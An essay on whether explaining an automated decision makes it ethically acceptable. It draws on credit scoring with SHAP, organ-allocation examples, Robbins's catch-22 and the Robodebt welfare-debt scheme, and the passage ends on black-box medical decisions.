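# Explainability and the Ethical Acceptability of Automated Decisions

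## What is the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it?

Explainability, a term used mainly in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can find out how or why a computer system produced a particular output. Systems that learn from data now score loan applications, rank patients waiting for organs, filter job candidates and flag possible military targets, and often nobody can trace how they got from input to output. Legislators and engineers have asked for explanations, and many of them hoped that an explanation would also help to settle whether a decision was fair. Whether it can is a question of ethics as much as computing.

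Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application based on a scoring model. If she asks how the bank reached its decision, it would explain by describing the model, the facts about her that went into it, and the score that came out. She may also ask whether the decision was right. To justify it, the bank would need to give reasons for basing loans on such a score at all and for setting the cutoff where it did. She could accept that the explanation is accurate and still reject those reasons.

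Her first question calls for an explanation, which is an account of how or why a decision actually came about. Her second calls for a justification, which consists of reasons somebody offers in favour of the decision to show that it is right, or at least permissible. An ethical assessment is broader than both. The assessor examines the decision's purpose, criteria, errors, effects, procedure, authority and alternatives against moral standards, and may condemn it. The assessor must consider the case against the decision as well as the bank's justification for it.

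Researchers distinguish explanation from justification in similar ways. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of the process that led to the decision, "factually and historically", intended to make the recipient understand. They define a justification as also assessing whether the decision was normatively acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies the distinction to the design of decision records, where evidence bears on how a decision arose, while the rule and the authority behind it bear on why it holds.

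Some writers use these terms more loosely. A survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats a justification as something that "explains why a decision is a good one" but that may not describe how the decider reached it. Philosophers also use "normative explanation" for an answer to a question such as "why was that wrong?" An explanation in this sense addresses the applicant's second question. This usage is harmless as long as nobody gives her a list of model weights as the answer to that question.

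A decision is automated when a computer system makes it, or settles it in practice, without a fresh human judgment. Decision support gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Tajouri and colleagues point out that most so-called decision tools only recommend, though their effects on the decision subject (the person whom the decision affects) may be just as large. If a loan officer approves every recommendation at a glance, the decisions are automated even if the bank's manual calls the system decision support.

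The demand for explanations is older than today's systems. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Models that learn from data usually have no such rules. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for techniques that would produce systems people could understand and trust, and its label "explainable AI", or XAI, became the name of a field. *AI4People* (Floridi et al., 2018) added a fifth principle, "explicability", to the four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and colleagues intended it to help people apply the other four principles, not to replace them.

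### Reasons that move people and reasons that favour an act

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not it moved anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually moved the agent, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. His profit gives her, as minister, no reason to introduce it, though the tax could still be a good one.

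Jonathan Dancy holds that people ask two questions about a single notion of a reason, whether it moved the agent and whether it favours the act. He warns against treating motivating and normative reasons as two kinds of thing. One consideration can answer both questions, as it would for an honest minister who cared about obesity. Derek Parfit treats normative reasons as objective and external to the agent, and holds that when we act for such a reason, it becomes our motivating reason too.

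Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, apply the distinction to automated decisions and introduce it with the example of a blood donor. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered, so he donates blood at a van visiting his university, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to know, and his belief that donating is a way to find out, explain why he donates. They don't justify it, because he puts other people at risk to learn something that his doctor could have told him equally well. Even someone who fully understands John's motive still has to consider the danger to patients and the alternative test before judging the donation.

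Babic and colleagues argue that an effective explanation of a model's output would have to give motivating reasons, which the available methods fail to do for complex models, while a justification needs only normative reasons. Their claim about justification seems right, but their claim about explanation fits people better than machines. A scoring model doesn't regard a low income as a reason for refusal, and Babic and colleagues themselves remark that machines have no readily discernible motivations.

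An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a category that better fits what such a model can offer. Explanatory reasons account for an action without being the consideration on which the agent acted. Othello's jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but he takes her supposed infidelity as the reason to kill her. The inputs and weights behind a credit score are explanatory in this sense. The motives belong to the people at the bank who chose to predict default, picked the data and set the cut-off, and an account of the model's arithmetic leaves those people out.

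### Kinds of explanation

Whether an answer counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) consider a bank that tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They grant that this may be a reason for the rejection, but as an explanation they rank it with "Because I said so", since it gives no insight into how the result came about. They also consider three true answers to the question of why a certain car is red. That it reflects light of certain wavelengths suits a physics class, that somebody painted it red suits a repair shop, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock suits a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red. For Besold and Uckelman, an answer is an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a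 more informed way.

Methods for explaining models can be classified in several ways, and more than one classification can apply to the same explanation. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the decision to refuse one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants. Applicants mostly want local explanations and regulators mostly want global ones, though either may need both.

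It also matters whether people can read the model itself. An interpretable model is simple enough for that, so the explanation comes with the design. Tajouri and colleagues give a miniature example:

$$\text{score} = -0.2 \cdot \text{income} - 0.3 \cdot \text{credit history} + 0.5 \cdot \text{recent defaults}$$

With a transparent credit-risk model, anyone can see how much a higher income or a better credit history lowers the risk score, and how much defaults raise it, for every applicant. People can't see this in an opaque model, either because it is too complex (a large neural network, for example) or because its owner keeps it secret. Engineers use post-hoc explanation for opaque models, applying a separate method that approximates or probes the model after it has produced its output.

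LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a well-known method of this sort. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each copy through the opaque model, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the resulting scores. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, but they hold only for applicants with similar data. Babic and colleagues compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere, so LIME's weights for Steve, who has been refused a loan, would differ from its weights for Stacey.

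An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output. Besold and Uckelman require a practical explanation only to approximate the truth. How much approximation is acceptable surely depends on the use. A rough account may help an applicant plan her next year and still be too rough for a court. Post-hoc methods can also go wrong in ways that the people receiving the explanations cannot detect.

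A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' examples, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned at least 1,200 a month and had no defaults in the past year. A contrastive explanation shows why she was refused rather than approved by comparing her with successful applicants, who had higher incomes and no recent defaults. The counterfactual is the one she can act on, but it can be given even for a rule that nobody should have adopted, since an arbitrary requirement can come with clear instructions for meeting it.

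### The refused loan in numbers

SHAP, a post-hoc method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, splits a single score into contributions from each feature. It uses Lloyd Shapley's method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Babic and colleagues explain it with a shared taxi. If Alice, who has the better passenger rating, books first, the ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, it costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50 dollars, which add up to the 20-dollar fare. In SHAP, the passengers are the applicant's features, and the amount to divide is the gap between her score and the average score.

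Tajouri and colleagues apply this to an invented credit model. It takes in facts about an applicant and puts out a number between 0 and 1, the estimated likelihood that she will fail to repay, so a high score is bad news. The bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold, *t*. This applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. Her score breaks down as

$$0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

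The 0.4 is the baseline, the model's average output across the whole dataset. Tajouri and colleagues label it a "base approval score", which is misleading because a larger number counts against approval. Her two defaults add the most to the estimated risk, 0.3, and her low income adds 0.2. Her stable job subtracts 0.1. The total, 0.8, is the model's estimate of the chance that she will not repay, and because it is above *t*, the bank turns her down.

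The example never gives *t* a value, and without one, the same four numbers are consistent with both a near miss and a hopeless case. If improving one feature leaves the other contributions unchanged, an average income would have been enough to save the application with *t* at 0.7, because 0.8 minus 0.2 is 0.6. With *t* at 0.45, she would have needed both an average income and an average default record. When a model's features interact, this subtraction is unreliable, because a SHAP value is an average over many combinations of features and doesn't show what one particular change would do.

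A global explanation of the model can be built from the same feature contributions by averaging the size of each one across all applicants, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. In Tajouri and colleagues' illustration, the averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for job. Recent defaults therefore rank first across all applicants, as they do for this one, but these averages can't show how the model produced any single score.

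### From the score to an "ought"

Suppose the bank gives the applicant the baseline, the contributions, the threshold, and even the code. These are all facts about what happened. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how they got there. In a passage from his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which appears as *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, he asks how the relation that "ought" expresses "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* gives the usual reading, that nobody can simply deduce a moral obligation from statements of fact. Philosophers call this Hume's Law, but Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that they disagree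 about what the passage means.

However that dispute is resolved, the facts that her score was 0.8 and the threshold was lower don't imply that the bank ought to have refused her. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that a bank ought to refuse anyone whose estimated risk exceeds that threshold. This premise is a moral or professional claim, and no further detail about the model can establish it. Likewise, if the breakdown had shown that her home address raised her score, that fact alone wouldn't show that the bank had acted wrongly. That conclusion would need the premise that lenders ought not to penalise people for where they live. In both cases, the explanation helps us judge the decision, but only when combined with a standard from outside the explanation.

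*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about methods such as LIME and SHAP. It separates four jobs that people lump together under "explanation": stating which inputs influenced the outcome, saying why the standards are just, telling the person how to correct or challenge the result, and naming who approved and supervises it. A breakdown of feature contributions does the first, but doing one of these jobs doesn't automatically do the others.

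Tajouri and colleagues draft the missing justification for the loan decision as a reply in which the bank appeals to its credit policy. The bank writes that the policy exists to keep applicants from taking on a financial risk they cannot bear, that the income threshold rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines that balance inclusion with responsible lending, and that applicants near the threshold can get another product or a second evaluation. A reasonable person could accept this and still be disappointed by the result. She could also challenge it by asking whether the policy really protects borrowers or mainly protects the bank.

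The reply might also be false. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but this may be cover for keeping out poorer or minority candidates. Supporting the local economy is a real reason to hire nearby, but whether it was the company's reason is a matter for explanation.

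A justification can also concern either a single decision or the use of a model as a whole. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the term only for the second, taking in everyone whom the model might affect, and leaves individual decisions to procedures for contesting them. It separates an epistemic part of justification (whether the model's output is reliable) from a moral part, which covers fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of decision subjects. Experts handle the epistemic part, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done it properly. This use of the term is narrower than the applicant's, since she wants to know whether the bank was right about *her*. But it shows that a bank can have excellent reasons to lend by a score and still wrong her, for example if the two defaults on her file belong to somebody with the same name.

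*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) draws the same distinction for legal decisions, also using credit scoring as its example. It treats the explanation of an algorithm's output as a heuristic for how the decision came about and argues that the law needs the justification. It reads European data-protection guidance as a request for justification, because the guidance asks lenders to give reasons why they consider certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The statutes are vaguer. Tajouri and colleagues find no definition of "explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its AI Act, and no explicit requirement of justification in the GDPR.

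### What an ethical assessment examines

Normative reasons usually compete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone. What you ought to do depends on how the two reasons weigh against each other. A bank defending its refusal of a loan will naturally list the reasons for refusing. An assessor also needs the reasons against, and the full list for the refused loan might run as follows.

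| Part of the assessment | What it asks about the loan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Should the bank decide who may borrow by predicting default, and what else does it use the score for? |
| Criteria | Are income, employment and past defaults fair grounds for refusing someone? |
| Errors | How often does the model fail people who would have repaid, or pass people who don't? |
| Distribution of effects | On whom do the refusals and the mistakes fall? |
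| Procedure | Does one rule apply to everyone, and can the applicant correct her data or get a second look? |
| Authority | Who approved this use of the model, and did they have the standing to do so? |
| Alternatives | Would a smaller loan, an interview or a simpler model have served as well at less cost to her? |

Some systems have problems in the first row. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that predicts when individual patients will die. Even if a hospital explains the prediction well, it must still consider whether patients should receive it, given how it may affect the rest of their lives.

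Possible criteria for allocating donated kidneys include need, the likelihood of a successful transplant and expected years of life. The reasons for including them are roughly utilitarian, that is, based on the good the organs will do. Many would say that race and religion should be excluded whatever the consequences. A model can't be used to settle which of these commitments should give way when they conflict.

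Errors and distribution are hard to separate in practice. Babic and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, where Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They observe that the White patients may simply be sicker, in which case the rule is still justified. Alternatively, the hospital's measure of sickness may miss illness more often in Black patients. The refusals would look the same in either case, but only the second would give the hospital a reason to reconsider its rule, or at least how it measures sickness.

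How a decision is made can matter morally, apart from its outcome. If a coin flip had set the order of patients, someone might defend even a very lopsided result because everybody faced the same odds. Babic and colleagues think a coin flip could be tolerable for vaccines in an emergency but wrong for organs in ordinary times. They also imagine the hospital switching from "sickest first" to "poorest first" halfway through, so that the totals come out balanced. Even if the final distribution looks fine, patients could object that nobody told them about the change or gave a reason for it.

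Their formula, a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the distribution of expected benefits and harms, does not explicitly include authority, which seems a gap. A decision is legitimate when someone entitled to make it does so by a proper procedure, and it can lack legitimacy even when its effects are good. A clerk who grants a loan to a deserving applicant without the authority to do so has still overstepped. Alternatives, the last row, counted against John, because his donation looked much worse once one remembered the doctor.

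An assessor should also distinguish excuses from justifications, as the philosopher J. L. Austin did in the 1950s. Someone who justifies an act argues that it was right, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but pleads ignorance or accident. If the credit bureau sent the bank another person's defaults and the bank had no way of knowing, the bank may have a good excuse, but it should still reconsider the applicant's loan.

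### Acceptable and accepted

A decision is ethically acceptable if it meets the moral standards that apply to it, and accepted if people go along with it. A survey can measure acceptance. Tajouri and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 27 percent of French students found Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, unfair. That finding is useful, but it is poor evidence of whether the platform is unfair, since either those students or the others may be wrong.

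Tajouri and colleagues use "acceptability" to mean something closer to acceptance. In their account, a decision is acceptable when the people who receive it see it as justified. Recipients must be able to endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation, even when the outcome goes against them. The test is still whether recipients assent, whereas Henin and Le Métayer, in a 2022 article, tied justification to an external norm such as a law or an ethical principle. The recipient-centred view has considerable merit as an account of how to talk to rejected applicants, but if it also defined which decisions are right, a bank could make its decisions right by persuading people.

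Babic and colleagues reject the idea that majority opinion alone can settle moral questions. They criticize the Moral Machine project, whose researchers asked large numbers of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash and then tried to draw moral conclusions from the most common preferences. They reply that slavery in America was as wrong when it had wide support as it is now. They accept that surveys of moral opinion can inform moral reasoning, provided that people then test the opinions against principles and theories and revise one or the other where they conflict. People can also reject a decision that is right. An applicant who could never have repaid a loan may be furious at a refusal that was accurate, fair and in her own interest, but her anger doesn't make the refusal wrong.

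## Does a good explanation make a decision acceptable?

A bank's refusal can be wrong even if the applicant understands every step of the explanation. Babic and colleagues hold that explaining an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically. The claim that explanation is not sufficient is easier to argue for, because a single unacceptable decision with a perfect explanation would establish it.

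### The argument

Babic and colleagues don't number their steps, but their case against sufficiency comes to roughly this:

1. A complete explanation of an automated decision identifies what produced it.
2. The decision is ethically acceptable only if there is a good enough moral justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms, or for the process that distributes them.
3. Such a justification consists of normative reasons.
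4. What produced a decision may not count in favour of it at all.
5. A person can therefore have a complete explanation of a decision that is not acceptable.

The opening premise is a concession to the other side. Babic and colleagues doubt that methods such as LIME and SHAP ever produce a complete explanation of an opaque model, but this argument doesn't depend on that doubt. It applies equally to a model simple enough for anyone to read.

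The premise about benefits and harms looks easier to dispute, but the argument still holds if we replace Babic and colleagues' moral standard with another standard for what ought to happen. For example, a lender might say that a bank may lend its own money to whomever it likes, however the benefits and harms are distributed. That permission is itself a normative reason, and an account of how the model computed the applicant's score doesn't include it.

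The remaining claim is that the causes of a decision may fail to support it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing the queue for donated organs. It properly weighs legitimate and widely accepted factors, but it also cuts a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. A patient who loses a place because of her car can get an exact explanation, but that wouldn't improve anyone's opinion of the algorithm.

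Babic and colleagues say that the car adds randomness to an otherwise fair process, but "arbitrary" would be a better word. A lottery gives every patient the same odds, whereas this rule always disadvantages the same people for something irrelevant to their need for a kidney. Someone might defend the rule by arguing that people with sports cars can afford better care while they wait. We would have to judge that argument on its merits, and the algorithm's transparency wouldn't make it any stronger.

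They use the example to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust, which is slightly different from saying that it is not sufficient for acceptability. Earlier in the same paper, they allow that a complete causal explanation "could be sufficient" for trust. The two remarks are compatible if understanding a process leads to trust only when the process turns out to be good. In that case, trust depends on our moral judgment of the process, and the explanation informs that judgment.

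Babic and colleagues' other main example is the mortality model mentioned earlier. They base it loosely on a system that Stanford University researchers built for palliative care. That system used a neural network and patients' health records to predict death within three to twelve months. Even if a doctor could fully explain a prediction, down to the test results that produced it, they would still ask whether disclosing it respects the patient's dignity and autonomy.

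Here the explanation is about how the model made its prediction, while the moral question is whether the doctor should disclose it. The same prediction might be a good reason to offer a patient palliative care early but a poor reason to give a predicted date of death to someone who has asked not to know. The explanation of how the model arrived at the date would be the same in both cases.

One might object that these explanations describe a mechanism when people want reasons. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that people want reasons. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to hear something like "he took my favorite stuffed animal", not that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. But he points out that a reason of this kind may or may not justify what she did. He also imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes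 the board look more balanced. The move happens to be the best one available, so it is justified, but the player's explanation doesn't justify it, and nobody should take his advice on the next move.

### The refused loan, fully explained

Suppose the bank gives the applicant from the earlier example a perfectly faithful explanation of her 0.8 score, including the threshold, and she understands all of it.

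She still doesn't know who chose the threshold or what they were trying to achieve. Say that a repaid loan earns the bank 100 dollars and an unpaid one costs it 400. The bank breaks even on an applicant whose risk of default is *p* when

$$(1 - p) \times 100 = p \times 400$$

which gives *p* = 0.2. A bank that refuses everyone above 0.2 is counting only its own money. Now suppose that somebody also counts a loss of 100 dollars to each applicant who would have repaid but didn't get the loan. Lending to a person who repays is then worth 200 dollars in all, and the threshold rises to one third. This applicant fails either way, but someone with a risk of 0.25 would get a loan under one threshold and not under the other. "Your risk was 0.25 and our limit is 0.2" would be a faithful explanation to give that person, and it contains nothing about whose losses the bank counted.

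She also doesn't know whether income should count. Robbins gives the similar case of an applicant who learns that an algorithm rejected him partly because of his high debt-to-income ratio. Robbins thinks the applicant would find this interesting but couldn't tell whether his ratio was high enough to justify the refusal, because that takes knowledge of lending. An expert can say how well income predicts default, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether people with low incomes should find it harder to borrow as a result, which is a moral and political matter.

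If the model's estimates are accurate on average, about 20 of every 100 applicants who score 0.8 would have repaid. The bank refuses all 100 and gives the 20 the same sort of explanation as the other 80. It never finds out who the 20 were, because it doesn't lend to them. Jasmine Leonard, writing for the RSA, a British charity, describes a person whom a lender wrongly classes as likely to default because she has no credit history. Knowing the reason wouldn't enable her to prove that she would have repaid, she argues, and the person can't build up a credit history retroactively. Leonard may be too pessimistic, since the explanation would help if the applicant did have a credit history and the lender had lost it. But where the facts are correct and the prediction is wrong, the explanation gives the applicant little she can use to challenge the decision.

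Finally, the applicant may object to using scores to make lending decisions at all. Even an accurate explanation of the score describes only one way of deciding, so it can't show that this way was better than those the bank never tried.

### A rule that anyone could state

The Australian government adopted a rule that was easy to state and used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it.

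The overview of the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times (2023), describes how Robodebt differed from earlier practice. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that welfare recipients declared with the figures that their employers gave to the tax office. When there was a mismatch, a compliance officer would look at the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details of each payment. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, the department proposed to work through 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible.

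A recipient got a letter telling her to go online and explain the mismatch. If she didn't respond, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread her earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. For any fortnight when this average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the system treated her as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10 percent penalty.

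An example with invented benefit rules shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight. A recipient can earn 200 dollars in a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that:

$$\text{benefit} = 600 - 0.5 \times (\text{income} - 200)$$

Maria's benefit falls to zero when her income reaches 1,400 dollars a fortnight. She works for 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars each, earning 26,000 dollars, and claims no benefit. Then her contract ends. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, reports this truthfully, and receives the full 600 dollars each time, so she owes the government nothing.

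Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, which makes 1,000 dollars a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been

$$600 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 200) = 200$$

so the system concludes that she received 400 dollars too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. Her debt is 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars, or 5,720 with the penalty.

A neighbour might instead have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit in 13 of them, and falsely declared that he was earning nothing. He really would owe 5,200 dollars. The annual figure from the tax office is the same for both people, so nobody could tell them apart by dividing it, however carefully.

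Maria's debt is easy to explain. She can check each step by hand, and the explanation is completely faithful because those steps are all that the system did. It also includes a true counterfactual. If she had earned 5,200 dollars or less that year, her average would have been no more than 200 dollars a fortnight and she would have had no debt. By the standards people usually apply to explanations of complex models, this one is excellent. But it also shows the problem with the debt, which is that it charges Maria for income in fortnights when she had none.

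The averaging rule was unlawful for the same reason. Australia's Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. In its overview, the commission called averaging "essentially unfair", since it treated many people as having income in periods when they had none. The rest of the process made it harder for them to correct the result. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years before, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so officials could have expected the system to average the incomes of many people who had never seen a letter.

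Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared, and in 2017 another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about government. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

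By then the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some took their own lives. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded what people had paid.

The Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's summary of the judgment, the terms included 112 million dollars, mainly interest for people who had paid invalid debts, and declarations that some of the government's decisions were not validly made. SBS notes that the settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed it in 2024, and the court approved a new one on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists 475 million dollars in compensation,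 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, so the compensation averages 3,800 dollars each. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. The original package of welfare measures was supposed to save 1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt.

Robodebt is a less clear example than the sports car because the government never properly explained the rule to the people it affected. Recipients who confirmed their annual earnings weren't warned that the department would average them, and a defender of explainability could reasonably call this a failure to explain. But a better explanation would not have made the debts acceptable. It would have helped Maria understand sooner why the department thought she owed 5,200 dollars, when she didn't owe the money.

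Ignorance of the rule only partly explains why the scheme kept going. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful, but the department kept using it for nearly three more years, apart from a pause for improvements. The commission's recommendations reflect both problems. It asked for plain-language explanations of automated decisions and for publication of the rules behind them, so that independent experts could examine those rules. It also asked for a clear route to review, a body with the power to audit automated systems for fairness, and a requirement that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

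### Knowing what ought to count

Anyone who knew that benefits depended on fortnightly income could see what was wrong with averaging. Without that knowledge, dividing an annual salary by 26 looks like a sensible way to estimate a fortnight's pay. Robbins's central argument is that an explanation helps us judge a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable grounds for it.

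He imagines that an algorithm refuses a loan and reports that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood whose residents are mostly dark-skinned. We can reject the refusal because we know that neither fact should matter. If the algorithm grants a loan and reports a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent, we can accept the decision. Suppose instead that an algorithm paints a modern picture and explains every brushstroke. We might find the explanation interesting, but we couldn't use it to reject a brushstroke, because there is no agreed list of considerations that justify one.

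Robbins considers an intermediate case from medicine, in which a diagnostic algorithm relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor couldn't immediately tell whether this was a good reason or a fluke in the data. She would have to test whether the colour was really associated with the disease, so the explanation would give her a hypothesis to investigate rather than grounds for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis.

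Robbins argues that this dependence creates what he calls a catch-22. If a decision calls for an explanation, somebody must be able to check that the algorithm used acceptable considerations. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning, in which the system finds its own patterns in data.

Babic and colleagues address this problem in a footnote. A law school might agree that only college grades and the score on the standard entrance test should count in admissions, without knowing how to weight them to pick out the most talented students. It could use machine learning to find the weights. Suppose Ana has 90 for grades and 60 on the test, while Ben has 70 and 85. With equal weights, Ben comes out ahead by 77.5 to 75. If grades count for 60 percent, Ana comes out ahead by 78 to 76. Everyone may agree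 on the two factors and still not know which applicant the school should admit.

The reply defeats the catch as Robbins states it, but its example doesn't support using an opaque model. Simple statistics are enough to find weights for two factors, and the result is a formula that anyone can read. The reply also means that to judge an explanation that includes weights, an assessor needs some idea of which weights are acceptable, as well as which factors are. For example, a lender might properly consider income but give it so much weight that nobody with a below-median income could borrow.

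Robbins also seems to assume that we need a full list of acceptable considerations before an explanation can be useful. But we can recognise height as a bad reason for refusing a loan without being able to list all the good ones. People often find out what they think should count by seeing a bad reason used. So Robbins overstates the catch, but is right that an explanation doesn't include the standard by which to judge it.

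### If explanations only enable assessment

Defenders of explainability can accept nearly all of this. Floridi and colleagues proposed their principle of explicability to help people apply other moral principles. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) calls explicability a prima facie duty, one that holds unless there is good reason to override it. He describes it as a way to check whether people are using AI fairly and justifiably. He argues that people affected by a decision need explanations to know whether their trust is warranted, and that people who use an algorithm need them to decide for themselves whether to follow it.

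Cheon responds directly to Robbins's example of the applicant with the high debt-to-income ratio. He says nobody claims that such an explanation is always enough for the applicant to judge the decision. She may also need other information and some background knowledge, but it doesn't follow that she can do without the explanation.

This seems right, and it means that the argument from insufficiency doesn't count against the more careful defenders of explainability. Babic and colleagues describe the literature they oppose as assuming that trust *requires* understanding. That assumption is about whether explanations are necessary, so the red sports car example has no bearing on it. The example refutes only the view that a clear explanation settles every question about a decision. Few philosophers would say this, but a company that answers every complaint with a list of feature contributions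 acts as if it were true.

Robodebt gives the defenders some support. Officials kept averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, and the commission thought this avoided the awkward question of whether the scheme needed new legislation. If the proposal had described the method honestly, ministers might have understood it and asked that question, which could have stopped the scheme before it started.

But the same case shows that people need more than an explanation. The lawyers at the Department of Social Services understood in 2014 how the averaging would work. They knew the legal standard, which was actual fortnightly income, and they raised the right concern. The scheme went ahead because people with the power to stop it either didn't hear of the problem or didn't act on it. Maria might have understood her debt perfectly and still lacked payslips from a firm that had since closed. If explanations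 matter because they enable assessment, their value depends on whether the people who receive them have a standard to judge by, the relevant facts and some way of changing the outcome.

Given a moral standard, an explanation can sometimes be enough to condemn a decision. Once we learn about the sports car, we know the hospital shouldn't use the organ algorithm as it stands, even if we haven't studied the rest of it. Babic and colleagues concede something close to this when they note that understanding can be sufficient for distrust. Approving a decision is harder because everything that matters has to be in order, including things that an account of the algorithm doesn't cover. A regulator who reads a faithful description of a bank's lending model may find a reason on the first page to reject it. If she finds no such reason in the whole description, she still has to ask what the bank is using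 the model for and what happened to the people it turned away.

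## Can a decision be acceptable if nobody can explain it?

Babic and colleagues also claim that an explanation isn't necessary, which is harder to accept. If they are right, a hospital or a welfare office may sometimes act on a model's output even though nobody can say how the model produced it.

Babic and colleagues' first example is the painkiller paracetamol. Doctors have recommended it for decades and patients trust it, yet pharmacologists still don't fully understand how it works. Babic and colleagues think this trust depends mostly on institutions, such as the clinical trials a drug must pass and the agency that approves it. They add that people wouldn't trust an approved drug if they believed the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patients' safety.

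The philosopher Alex John London makes a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They relied on aspirin for most of a century before anyone could say how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. London argues that theories about the body are often too incomplete to guide treatment on their own, and that doctors are justified in using a treatment when they have good evidence that it helps. If the same is true of software, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it can't explain it may be harming its patients. But London says hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which somebody has tested it.

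A convincing mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often preceded sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial that researchers stopped early in 1989, patients taking two of the drugs died at a higher rate than patients taking a placebo.
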